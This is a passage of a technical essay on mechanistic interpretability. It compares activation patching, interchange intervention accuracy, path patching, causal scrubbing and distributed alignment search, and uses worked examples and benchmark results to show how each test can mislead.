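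A translation may also exist but discard too much. The preprint by Geiger and colleagues describes a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. One neuron holds $a - b$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, a second does the same for $b - a$, and a third holds $a + b$. The output is half the sum of all three. They simplify the network by ignoring the third neuron, merging the other two into one variable, and reducing that variable's values to whether $a$ is at least as large as $b$. The resulting algorithm returns $a$ if it is and $b$ otherwise, which is correct for every input.

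They present this algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network, but it fails an interchange intervention. Take the base (1, 2) and the source (9, 3). The first number is larger in the source, so copying the source's yes-or-no variable makes the algorithm return the first number of the base, 1. In the network, the two copied neurons are 6 and 0 and the third stays at 3, so the output is 4.5. The copied neurons encode how much larger one number is, and the network's last step uses that amount, which the yes-or-no variable leaves out. This error doesn't affect the theory, but it shows how easily an algorithm that matches a network's outputs perfectly can seem to describe its internal workings.

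### One mismatch and many matches

Constructive abstraction requires the network and the high-level model to match under every aligned intervention, so a single mismatch refutes it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* gives a small example in which a network receives two truth values and should answer "true" only if both are true. The hypothesis is that one hidden unit holds the first value and another holds the second. The network adds the two units and answers "true" if the sum is above 1.

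The first unit is 0.45 on the input (true, false), and the second unit is 0.5 on (false, true). If one copies the first unit's value from the (true, false) run into the (false, true) run, the algorithm combines "true" with "true" and outputs "true". The network's sum is only 0.95, so it outputs "false". Testing the network's behaviour alone would not reveal this mismatch, because its output is correct on all four ordinary inputs. The values 0.45 and 0.5 never occur together in an ordinary run.

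A mismatch refutes only the pairing of an algorithm with a particular alignment, so the algorithm itself may still be correct. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* uses the tiny network described earlier, which performs the same task with different weights. Its hidden values on (0, 1) are −0.34 and 0.94, and its first hidden value on (1, 1) is 0.60. Copying that value into the (0, 1) run gives an output of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false", although the algorithm predicts "true". But the hidden values are just the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back and swapping the first of the resulting coordinates makes every prediction succeed, so the first test failed because its alignment put the algorithm's variables in the wrong place.

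Researchers rarely find perfect agreement in large networks, so they usually report interchange intervention accuracy. Let $f$ be the network's chosen answer, $a$ the algorithm, $v$ the variable and $h$ the aligned site. For $N$ pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(b,s)} \mathbb{1}\Big[f\big(b;\; h \leftarrow h(s)\big) = a\big(b;\; v \leftarrow v(s)\big)\Big],$$

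where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. In the network with the two truth values, there are 16 pairs of inputs for each of the two units. The answers disagree in 6 of these 32 tests, which gives an accuracy of 81.25%. A single training step on one of the mismatches raised this to 100% without changing the network's answer to any ordinary input.

A unit with no influence on the output would score 75% on this task, because it passes every test where the swap shouldn't change the answer, and most of the tests are of that kind. An accuracy of 81.25% is only 6.25 points higher. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and the source are always the same input, interchange intervention accuracy is just the network's ordinary accuracy. It therefore makes sense to compare a score with what an unconnected unit would get, or to report results separately for the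 swaps that should change the answer.

An accuracy of 100% proves abstraction only if the tests cover every aligned intervention. Otherwise, it supports approximate abstraction for interventions like those sampled. If one input pair in a thousand fails, a random sample of a thousand pairs has about a 37% chance of containing no failures. A more serious problem is that the sampled interventions may be easy ones. Asiaee tested a smaller version of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, keeping only the 256 of one layer's 512 units whose activations varied most. The two networks gave the same answer in 99% of tests when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

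Averaging the results is also a choice. In the general definition of approximate abstraction by Geiger and colleagues, the researcher chooses how to compare two outcomes, which interventions to sample and how to combine the results. Interchange intervention accuracy compares outputs as equal or unequal and takes the average. Other definitions use the largest disagreement instead. An average may be enough for a useful description of a network, but someone relying on that description to rule out a dangerous error might care more about the worst case.

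We learn more about a site from a full set of matches than from an effect size. If the partial-sum hypothesis succeeds for every pair, then $h$ provides $x + y$ to the rest of the network, and $z$ reaches the output by another route. Geiger and colleagues observe that $h$ may still correlate with $z$. The result only rules out that later steps use any information $h$ carries about $z$. A method that gives $h$ a single number for its contribution to the output can't determine which information later steps use.

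### A swap between two inputs with the same answer

Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network allows a test that an ordinary patching study would probably never include. The network's task, called hierarchical equality, is to compare two pairs of shapes. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair is equal and another for whether the second is, and it answers "true" if the two variables have the same value.

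In the base (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair is equal, and in the source (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), only the second pair is. The answer to both is "false". If the variable for the first pair takes its value from the source, both pairs count as unequal, and the algorithm answers "true". Copying the four corresponding neurons from the source makes the network answer "true" as well. A recovery score would be useless here because it divides by the difference between the two ordinary outputs, which have the same answer. Someone looking for a clean and a corrupted prompt would therefore discard these two inputs, though they provide one of the most informative tests of the algorithm.

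Replacing both variables allows 531,441 combinations of base and source inputs, and replacing one at a time allows another 6,561 for each variable. Geiger and colleagues checked them all by computer, and the network always agreed with the algorithm. The number of tests matters because the output has only two possible values. If inputs are chosen uniformly, four neurons with no influence on the output would still pass 5 out of every 9 tests of the first variable.

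Geiger and colleagues wrote the weights to implement the algorithm, so this result checks the method but provides no evidence about what networks learn. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports on a network that learned the task from examples. Distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the hidden values, produced an alignment with 100% accuracy. Training had apparently produced a network with the same structure as the algorithm, which is an obvious one for people to write down.

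### Fidelity claims and effect claims

Asiaee's two classes of claim differ in what the researcher offers as an explanation. In an abstraction-fidelity claim, the researcher offers a simpler object that should behave like the network. The object can be a hand-written algorithm, but it can also be a pruned or compressed network, so an explanation can pass a test of abstraction fidelity and still be hard to understand.

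A claim about a component's effect includes no high-level model to compare with the network, so the researcher tests it by intervening on the original network alone. Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences about two people. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972 for every set, and the smallest set, which contained only Name Movers, scored 0.964.

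These three heads are in a similar position to $h$ in the total network. As with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring them also restores the result of earlier computation, which here is the choice of which name to copy. A score of 0.964 is good evidence that the heads pass on nearly everything the output depends on. It doesn't show that three heads can do the task, and it can't show how the network rejects the repeated name.

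That doesn't count against effect claims when they answer the researcher's question. Wang and Lu wanted to know how deep in an image classifier one can still undo the influence of a misleading background by replacing the states at the background's original location. They found that the replacement stopped working only in later layers, after the differences caused by the background had spread to other locations. They didn't need an algorithm for how the classifier recognizes birds to find the layers where the correction still works.

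Asiaee places causal scrubbing near the boundary between the classes because its result can count as either kind of evidence, depending on the score. Such borderline cases suggest that the classes may be less separate than their definitions imply.

### Patching as a test of a nearly empty model

A stronger reason for doubt is the three-variable chain that Geiger and colleagues use to describe complete mediation. In this model, the input affects the output only through $h$, and the values of $h$ are just the activations, with no meaning attached.

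This chain predicts that if nothing bypasses $h$, copying $h$ from the source run must produce the source's output. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the counterfactual label is 15, and the total network passes. The recovery score measures how close a network comes to the chain's prediction. By this reasoning, every study that reports recovery has tested a high-level model, whether or not the researchers thought of it that way.

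*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows the overlap. It reports interchange intervention accuracy for Pythia language models but defines it as the share of patched runs in which the model predicts the source's target token. In the best layer, the models with at least 160 million parameters reached 0.92 to 0.98 on pairs from the same group of examples. The smallest model, Pythia-70m, reached only 0.28, but this matched its accuracy without a patch. The patches replaced the whole residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction. At the last layer, such a patch reproduces the source's output in any transformer, because the output at that position depends only on what was replaced. The study reasonably uses these figures to check that its patches can detect an effect, but the figures don't test whether the model follows a particular algorithm.

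The choice of label can change which network scores higher. In the invented example, over all pairs of inputs, the total network scores 100% and the partial-sum network 10% if the label is the source's answer. The scores swap if the label comes from the hypothesis that $h$ holds $x + y$. To interpret an interchange intervention accuracy of 95%, a reader therefore needs to know which model produced the labels.

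Most patches recover only part of the behaviour, so a simple chain from input to intermediate variable to output is false for them. Adding an arrow directly from input to output fixes this, but the resulting model fits every network exactly, because its functions are the network's own functions under new names. No experiment can then refute it, and computing its prediction for a patch amounts to running the patched network. The three-variable model is therefore testable when the claim is complete mediation, whereas an effect size of 0.4 only rules out a zero effect.

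The high-level models considered so far can be arranged by how much they commit the researcher to:

| High-level model | Claim about $h$ | Predicted output after the swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Input → output | None | None |
| Input → $h$ → output, with a direct arrow from input to output | None beyond what the network itself computes | Whatever the network gives |
| Input → $h$ → output | Everything the output needs passes through $h$ | 15 |
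| Add $x$ and $y$, then add $z$ | $h$ holds $x + y$ | 12 |

Formally, patching and a full model test differ in how much the hypothesis specifies. Every row uses the same replacement and the same comparison of outputs, and the theory of causal abstraction covers them all. Asiaee's division is still useful because researchers usually work near one end or the other. In practice, the tests differ in whether the hypothesis specifies an output that the researcher could not have seen in either ordinary run. The hypothesis in the last row does, and there the model test can expose errors that a high recovery score would hide.

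A more detailed hypothesis is also easier to refute, but only if the test includes inputs on which it could fail. The swap from (4, 2, 3) tested a complete algorithm but could not distinguish it from two false ones. The experiments on GPT-2 small that varied a name and its position separately did not derive each prediction from a complete algorithm, yet they ruled out the idea that certain heads pass on mainly the name. I would therefore judge a test by how many plausible rival explanations predicted a different result.

 

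*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports a case in which a more detailed hypothesis changed the conclusion. The study applied distributed alignment search to a language model trained to judge entailment between sentences that differ in one word. A high-level model with a single variable for the relation between the two words reached an accuracy of 100%. But a further search inside the aligned site found separate representations of each word, so the site held the identities of both words, from which the relation could be worked out. In the network trained on hierarchical equality, the same search found no such parts, so that site seems to hold the relation itself.

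## Methods that lie between localization and a full model test

Some experiments test more than whether a component matters but less than a complete algorithm. A researcher may claim that one head directly influences another, or that a unit holds the same information on two different inputs, without explaining how the network arrives at its answer. Path patching and causal scrubbing can both test such claims. The strength of the evidence depends on which hypothesis the researcher tests, and researchers have used these methods to test very different ones.

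### Path patching

When an experimenter replaces a head's output, every later component that receives this output can change. Path patching limits the change to a chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find which heads in GPT-2 small act on one another directly.

The head whose output changes is the sender, $h$. The receiver, $r$, might be the logits, or the query of a later head, which is the vector that determines where that head attends. The experimenter runs the network on the base $b$ and the source $s$ and saves the activations. In a third run, again on $b$, the sender takes its value from $s$, and all the other heads, $F$, stay frozen at their values on $b$. The MLPs respond as usual, so the change can reach the receiver through them or along the residual stream, but not through another head. The experimenter saves the receiver's value from this run. In a last run on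 $b$, only the receiver takes the saved value, and everything after it responds normally:

$$r^{*} = r\big(b;\; h \leftarrow h(s),\; F \leftarrow F(b)\big), \qquad \text{output} = f\big(b;\; r \leftarrow r^{*}\big).$$

In path patching, the receiver's new value $r^{*}$ comes from a run that the experimenter has already altered with an interchange intervention. This makes path patching a recursive interchange intervention. The simple definition doesn't cover it because there may be no ordinary input on which the receiver takes the value $r^{*}$.

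Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to distinguish a component that mediates another's effect from one that amplifies it, which ordinary patching can't do. Suppose a component A is 0 on the base and 1 on the source. In one circuit, B doubles A, and only B feeds the output. In another, B copies A, and the output is A + B. Patching A raises the output by 2 in both. Patching only the direct path from A to the output changes nothing in the first circuit, where B mediates A's effect, and raises the output by 1 in the second, where B amplifies it.

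Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They patched the path from each head at the last position of the prompt to the logits, using sentences with three random names as sources. This located three heads whose patching greatly lowered the logit difference and two whose patching raised it.

Wang and colleagues called the first three heads Name Movers, which is a claim about function and needed other evidence. On average, these heads gave the correct name an attention weight of 0.59. The more strongly they attended to a name, the more their output raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). The researchers also calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This calculation uses the head's weights and no patching.

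They then made the Name Movers' queries the receivers and tested every earlier head as a sender. Patching four of these heads, the S-Inhibition heads, lowered the logit difference. Because the receivers were queries, the four heads must influence where the Name Movers attend. A head that only raised the score of "Mary" would have no effect through the queries. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the main part of the four heads' signal steers attention away from the first or the second name in the sentence, depending on which one is repeated.

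*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. The paper describes it as a test of localization, which by its definition "does not consider what computations" the parts perform. A hypothesis is a list of important paths. The researcher predicts that the output will stay the same when all the other paths receive a different input.

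Giving each path its own input requires copying every component whose output goes to more than one place. In a small network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and connections that skip each of them, this produces four paths and four copies of the input:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Changing only $x_3$ tests whether the second layer uses what the first layer computed. Changing the output of $f_0$ everywhere would not isolate this, because the first layer also feeds the output directly.

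Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test an explanation of induction heads, which help a model repeat earlier text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the simplest explanation, a head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came before. The induction head then looks for a token that followed "N" and copies it. This explanation implies that each input of the induction head needs only certain paths, and the researchers tested those paths in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. They scored the result on a scale where 0% means no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant and 100% means the same loss as the original network on every example.

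The simplest explanation scored 28.2%. Revising the paths, mainly by letting first-layer heads pass on the token at their own position, raised the score to 48.6%. The score for the part about what the induction head copies rose from 64.1% to 86.2%, and for the part about what it looks for, from 48.7% to 72.6%. The score for the part about how it recognizes the right token rose only from about 53% to 55.8%, which suggests that the head also uses tokens further back.

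So a method that its developers classify as localization produced evidence against a mechanistic explanation, at least as a complete account of this network. This was possible because the explanation specified what information each part of the head should need. A list of paths chosen only for their large effects would not have supported that conclusion.

### Causal scrubbing

In causal scrubbing, the hypothesis determines which inputs are interchangeable. If a unit $h$ holds some variable, then replacing its activation with one from any other input that has the same value of that variable should not change the network's behaviour. The researcher tests this prediction by making such replacements.

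The three networks that add $x$, $y$ and $z$ illustrate this. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (0, 3, 7). Since $x + y$ is 3 in both, the hypothesis that $h$ holds $x + y$ predicts that the output stays at 6. The table also includes the earlier swap from (4, 5, 6), where the same hypothesis predicts a change to 12. It adds a fourth network, in which $h$ has no influence on the output because all three digits are added elsewhere.

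| Network | Output after the swap from (0, 3, 7), predicted 6 | Output after the swap from (4, 5, 6), predicted 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-sum | 6 | 12 |
| Copying | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 15 |
| $h$ without influence | 6 | 6 |

Either swap rules out the copying and total networks. Only the swap that should change the output rules out the network that ignores $h$.

The full scrubbing procedure provides another way to detect this network. The hypothesis implies that the rest of the network supplies only $z$, so the researcher can also run everything outside $h$ on another input with the same $z$, such as (7, 4, 3). The partial-sum network still adds 3 and 3 to get 6, but the network that ignores $h$ now outputs 14. Causal scrubbing thus tests claims about both $h$ and what the rest of the network contributes, and running only the first swap is a much weaker test.

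On the AI Alignment Forum, Erik, a researcher who has also proposed a related method, compares causal scrubbing with the test developed by Geiger and colleagues. In their test, the researcher intervenes on both the network and the explanation and compares the two outputs. In causal scrubbing, the explanation only determines which swaps to make, and the researcher compares the network's outputs with and without those swaps. This is convenient when the network and the explanation produce different kinds of output, such as a continuous loss and a few discrete values.

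However, it also means that a vague explanation can pass too easily. Erik describes an explanation in which every component matters and stores everything it receives. This explanation permits no swap that would alter any of that information, so causal scrubbing always accepts it, while the other methods in the comparison reject it. A commenter who works with causal scrubbing replied that the restriction to unchanged values isn't essential and that nobody had yet written up an extension.

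Causal scrubbing also compares average outputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A network that gave 5 on half the runs and 7 on the other half would match a predicted average of 6. Interchange intervention accuracy would count each of these runs as a failure.

In another respect, causal scrubbing is stricter. It gives every path its own copy of the input, so the researcher can combine values from more inputs than an intervention on the ordinary network allows. The computation needed for one such run can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

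Early interchange tests had a different weakness because they replaced only one variable at a time. If a network takes a majority vote among several copies of the same computation, altering one copy doesn't change the result. Erik shows that a false explanation, in which the copies have different roles, can then pass every test. Later versions of the test expose the error by replacing several variables at once.

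Both methods test only the final output, so an explanation can pass even if it includes steps that the network doesn't perform, provided those steps never affect the answer. Erik expects the methods to agree in most practical cases, but each can accept an explanation that the other rejects. Readers therefore can't infer from either method's name that an explanation passed the harder test.

### Exploratory and confirmatory patching

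Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of patching. In exploratory patching, a researcher usually replaces one component at a time across the whole model to find the ones that matter and form a hypothesis. In confirmatory patching, the researcher has a proposed circuit and replaces many components at once to check that nothing is missing from it. They give causal scrubbing as a well-known example of confirmatory patching.

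Exploration and confirmation call for different prompts. For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend pairs that differ in one narrow respect, which makes it easier to tell what each component tracks. Confirmation needs prompts that differ in every variable in the proposed circuit. The researcher then corrupts everything outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour survives. With narrow prompts, this check would be too easy to pass, because a component wrongly left out of the circuit might have the same value in both runs.

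The direction of copying matters here too, because denoising can succeed with only a cross-section of the circuit, while the confirmatory noising test requires all of it. In the imagined "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, restoring two paths in a corrupted run is enough to bring back "Prize": the path from "Nobel" to the head that copies it and the path from "Peace" to the neuron. If the researcher instead corrupts every path outside the circuit, the path from the head to the neuron must also stay clean to keep that output.

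Wang and colleagues used path patching to search for heads, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used it to test an explanation they had already written down. But a confirmatory test does not have to be about what the model computes. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit, they confirmed only that the circuit contained most of what the behaviour required. They could have got the same result even if they had completely misunderstood what the circuit's 26 heads do.

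### An exploratory search followed by a model test

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went from exploration to a full model test within one study. They gave language models short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model had to say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character could not know. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 cases that the model answered correctly.

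In the exploratory stage, Prakash and colleagues used a base story that left out the character in the question, so the correct answer was "unknown", and a source story that included the character. They copied residual-stream states from the source at different layers and positions, which showed where the missing information travelled before the answer changed to "beer". They call these replacements interchange interventions and report their accuracy, but they say that this stage doesn't identify what information the states carry.

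They then wrote an algorithm that gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it is the first or second of its kind in the story. The algorithm stores the IDs of the matching character and container alongside each drink. To answer the question, it looks up the IDs of the character and container mentioned there, finds the drink stored with them, and retrieves that drink's ordering ID. It then follows this ID as a pointer to fetch the drink itself. The researchers call each such retrieval a lookback.

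Under the algorithm, copying a state from one story into another can produce an answer that is correct for neither. Suppose the base story mentions "beer" and then "coffee", and its correct answer is "coffee". The source story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so its answer is "tea", the first drink. The experimenters copy the state at the last token of the prompt from the source into the base. If this state already holds the answer, the output should become "tea". If it still holds only a pointer to the first drink, the output should become "beer".

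Both predictions were correct, but at different depths. The model output "beer" when the researchers patched layers 34 to 52, and "tea" in all 80 cases when they patched layers beyond 56. The model therefore seems to follow the pointer between layers 52 and 56. A score that measured only movement from "coffee" towards "tea" would have missed the pointer, because it would have counted "beer" as a failed patch.

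To test an earlier stage of the algorithm, the researchers replaced the states of the characters and containers with states from a story in which the order was reversed. If the drink tokens can respond to the replacement, both the stored IDs and the pointer change, so they still match and the answer should stay the same. If the drink tokens are held fixed, only the pointer changes, and the answer should switch to the other drink. The answer switched reliably only when the drink tokens were fixed, in layers 20 to 34. This is good evidence for this stage, because we would not expect the effect of a patch that simply disrupted the story to depend on the drink tokens in this way.

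In the remaining tests, Prakash and colleagues found the stored IDs at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38. When the stories included a statement that one character could see the other, they also found signs of a third lookback, which brings in information about the observed character. They couldn't establish exactly what this lookback retrieves because their stories have only two characters.

The small stories also limit what the main result shows. A state that recorded the drink's position in the text, instead of its rank among the drinks, would presumably have produced "beer" as well. Stories with more drinks and sentences of varying length could separate these explanations. Even so, the tests ruled out the simpler idea that the last token carries the answer from the start. A large effect in the exploratory stage could not have ruled that out.

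### Two standards in one benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), scores the two kinds of claim separately. One track scores circuits, and the other scores proposed locations for a variable from a high-level model. Both tracks replace a component's value with its value on another input, which the benchmark fixes in advance. In the circuit track, replacing everything outside the circuit should leave the behaviour nearly unchanged. In the variable track, an intervention on the network should have the same effect as the matching intervention on the high-level model.

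The benchmark uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Its four shared tasks use the sentences about two names, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The variable track adds a task on the country, continent and language of cities. Researchers develop their methods on public data and submit the results for evaluation on a private test set.

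#### Circuits

Let $m(\mathcal{C})$ be the logit difference that a circuit produces, $m(\mathcal{N})$ that of the full network, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the network with every component replaced. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

which has the same form as the recovery score. Mueller and colleagues calculate it for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, so that a method can't succeed through a lucky choice of size. If $k$ is the proportion of connections in the circuit $\mathcal{C}_k$, the two final scores are

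$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)\big|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high when a method's circuits perform the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is at its best value, 0, when the circuits behave like the network, including its weaknesses. If all of a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5, perhaps because they left out components that work against the correct answer, the method would have a high CPR of 1.5 but a poor CMD of 0.5.

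The best method overall was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch instead of running every patch. On the sentences about names, it had a CMD of 0.03 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Patching each connection exactly did slightly better there, at 0.02. On the same task in the small model Qwen-2.5, however, exact patching did much worse than attribution patching, with a CMD of 0.49 compared with 0.02.

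Exact patching also did badly in a network that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit. When they ranked connections by their exact indirect effects, the ranking scored 0.28 on a measure where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.5. They suggest that they may have used too few examples, since exact patching is slow. They say a more basic problem is that measuring each connection alone may not predict what happens when many change together.

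#### Variables

For multiple-choice questions, the high-level model first finds the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter. Suppose the correct option is the fourth in the base, with the letter D, and the second in the source, with the letter Q. Intervening on the position should give B, the letter of the second option in the base, while intervening on the answer should give Q. Prakash and colleagues used the same contrast to separate a pointer from the answer it points to.

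Locating a variable means choosing a layer, a token and part of the activation there. The simplest baseline replaces the whole activation vector. Distributed alignment search uses the high-level model's predictions to learn which part of the vector to replace. It gave the best results most consistently.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a later competition that used the benchmark. In the variable track, one team submitted two extensions of distributed alignment search that add non-linear functions during training. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B at the best layer, in percent:

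| Task and variable | Whole vector | Distributed alignment search | Best competition entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: answer letter | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice: position of the answer | 68 | 91 | 94 |
| Science questions: answer letter | 100 | 99 | none |
| Science questions: position of the answer | 72 | 84 | none |
| Cities: country | 53 | 64 | 79 |
| Cities: continent | 62 | 83 | 89 |
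| Cities: language | 57 | 70 | 79 |
| Addition: carried digit | 45 | 65 | 65 |

The scores of 100% for the answer letter are weak evidence about the network's algorithm. The predicted output is the source's answer, so, as with the Pythia models, a late patch of the whole state will succeed whatever algorithm the network follows. The position of the answer is a harder test, because the predicted letter can differ from the answers to both inputs. Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible enough search may find variables that the network doesn't use, so the gains from the non-linear entries need further checks.

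Three teams submitted eight methods to the competition's circuit track. The best entry on CPR averaged the importance scores that four methods gave to each connection. On the names task in GPT-2 small, it scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the benchmark's leading attribution method. Its circuits therefore favoured the correct answer far more strongly than the full network does. Another entry, which discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples of the data, did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best, because the answer depends on the metric.

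The benchmark also turns the earlier findings about the S-Inhibition heads into a quantitative high-level model that predicts the logit difference from two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. When Mueller and colleagues assigned whole heads to the signals, the best assignment gave the name to one of the four heads and the position to the other three. Distributed alignment search did better by using parts of the heads, with mean squared errors of 2.08 for the name and 2.20 for the position. These correspond to typical errors of about 1.5 logits, so the two signals roughly describe what the heads do.

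The gap between the two standards is clearest in arithmetic. For Llama-3.1, the leading attribution methods reached a CMD that rounds to 0.00, averaged over addition and subtraction. Very small circuits have little weight in this score, but larger ones evidently matched the full network almost perfectly. In the variable track, the high-level model for addition has a variable for whether a one is carried, which happens when the last digits add up to ten or more. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, replacing the base's value of this variable with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. At the best layer, Llama gave the predicted answer in only 65% of such tests, and the competition entry did no better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the network may have no such variable, or may represent it in a form that their methods can't find.

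## How tests against a high-level model can mislead

Distributed alignment search, the most consistent method in the benchmark's variable track, learns from the high-level model's predictions. If such a search is flexible enough, it may produce agreement with an algorithm that the network doesn't follow. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can also be weaker evidence than it looks for several other reasons, some of which affect recovery scores just as much.

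### Replacement within a learned subspace

A network can spread one variable over many neurons, and the same neurons can carry other variables too, so swapping whole neurons may transfer too much information or too little. To address this, distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of the activation that gives the variable its own coordinates.

The researcher chooses a site and decides how many dimensions, $k$, the variable may occupy. Let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with $k$ ones and otherwise zeros. The replacement rotates both activations, takes $k$ coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back:

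$$h^{*} = R^{\top}\big((I-D)\,R\,h(b) + D\,R\,h(s)\big).$$

For each training pair, the algorithm supplies the counterfactual label, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make that label more probable. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. With $k=1$, the variable occupies a single direction $v$ of length 1, and the formula becomes

$$h^{*} = h(b) + \big(v^{\top}h(s) - v^{\top}h(b)\big)\,v.$$

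If $D$ consists entirely of ones, the rotation cancels out and what remains is an ordinary swap of the whole activation.

### Unrestricted alignment maps

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that with an arbitrary invertible map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, as long as the swapped values come from runs on actual inputs. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs never produce the same state in any layer, that for each possible output every layer has some state that leads to it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, though they acknowledge exceptions.

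The three-digit example shows roughly why this works. Suppose that each hidden state identifies the digits the network received. A flexible map can compute $x + y$ from the state, store it in one coordinate, and store a code unique to the input in the others. Copying the first coordinate from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) then gives a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can translate this combination back into any spare hidden state, including one from which the network outputs 12, so the prediction can succeed even though the map did the addition.

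Such a map might exist but be impossible to find by training, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps and compared them with rotations. They first used a small network that had learned the hierarchical equality task. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the two equalities are separately available. With the non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. The non-linear maps also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

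Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on completing sentences such as the one about John and Mary. The algorithm had one variable, for whether the giver is the first or second person named. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, while those with 31 and 70 million did not. Yet a non-linear map scored 100% in randomly initialized models of every size. In the largest model, the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

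One reply is that the same study gives some grounds for preferring rotations. The non-linear maps scored poorly when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, so they had not found a general variable for the order of the names. The IIA for rotations also followed the 410-million-parameter model's progress much more closely, approaching 100% only once the model was fully trained. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the preference on these grounds, and even rotations sometimes gave an IIA above the model's ordinary accuracy. A score that high should be a warning sign, because it suggests the search has added some ability the network lacked.

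There was a similar dispute about probes, because a powerful classifier can learn a variable that the network doesn't use. In both cases, it is sensible to repeat the search on a network with random weights and test it on unfamiliar names. If the score stays high with random weights, it is weak evidence about what training produced.

Plain patching avoids this problem because it has no map to train. Interchange tests that swap whole activations, including those on BERT in 2020, avoid it too. The problem comes from learning the alignment, so a recovery score would be just as vulnerable if someone trained a map to maximize it.

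### Dormant pathways

Restricting the map to a rotation doesn't remove every problem. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe a network with three hidden units that returns its input. The units hold $(x, 0, x)$ on input $x$, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with the input but has no influence on the output. The second could influence the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. The third carries $x$ to the output.

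Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Copying the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. Copying the first two units leaves the output at 1, because the hidden state becomes (5, 0, 1). But copying only the direction halfway between those two units makes the hidden state (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The difference in the first unit has activated the second, so this direction passes every test of the hypothesis that it carries $x$.

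Makelov and colleagues argue that transformer MLPs offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP multiplies 3,072 neuron activations by a matrix to produce 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the activation space have no effect on its output. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the position of the repeated name, first in the neuron activations of the layer 8 MLP and then in the residual stream after that layer. A successful swap should make the model prefer the wrong name. In the table, a reduction of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer prefers either name.

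| Replaced part | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
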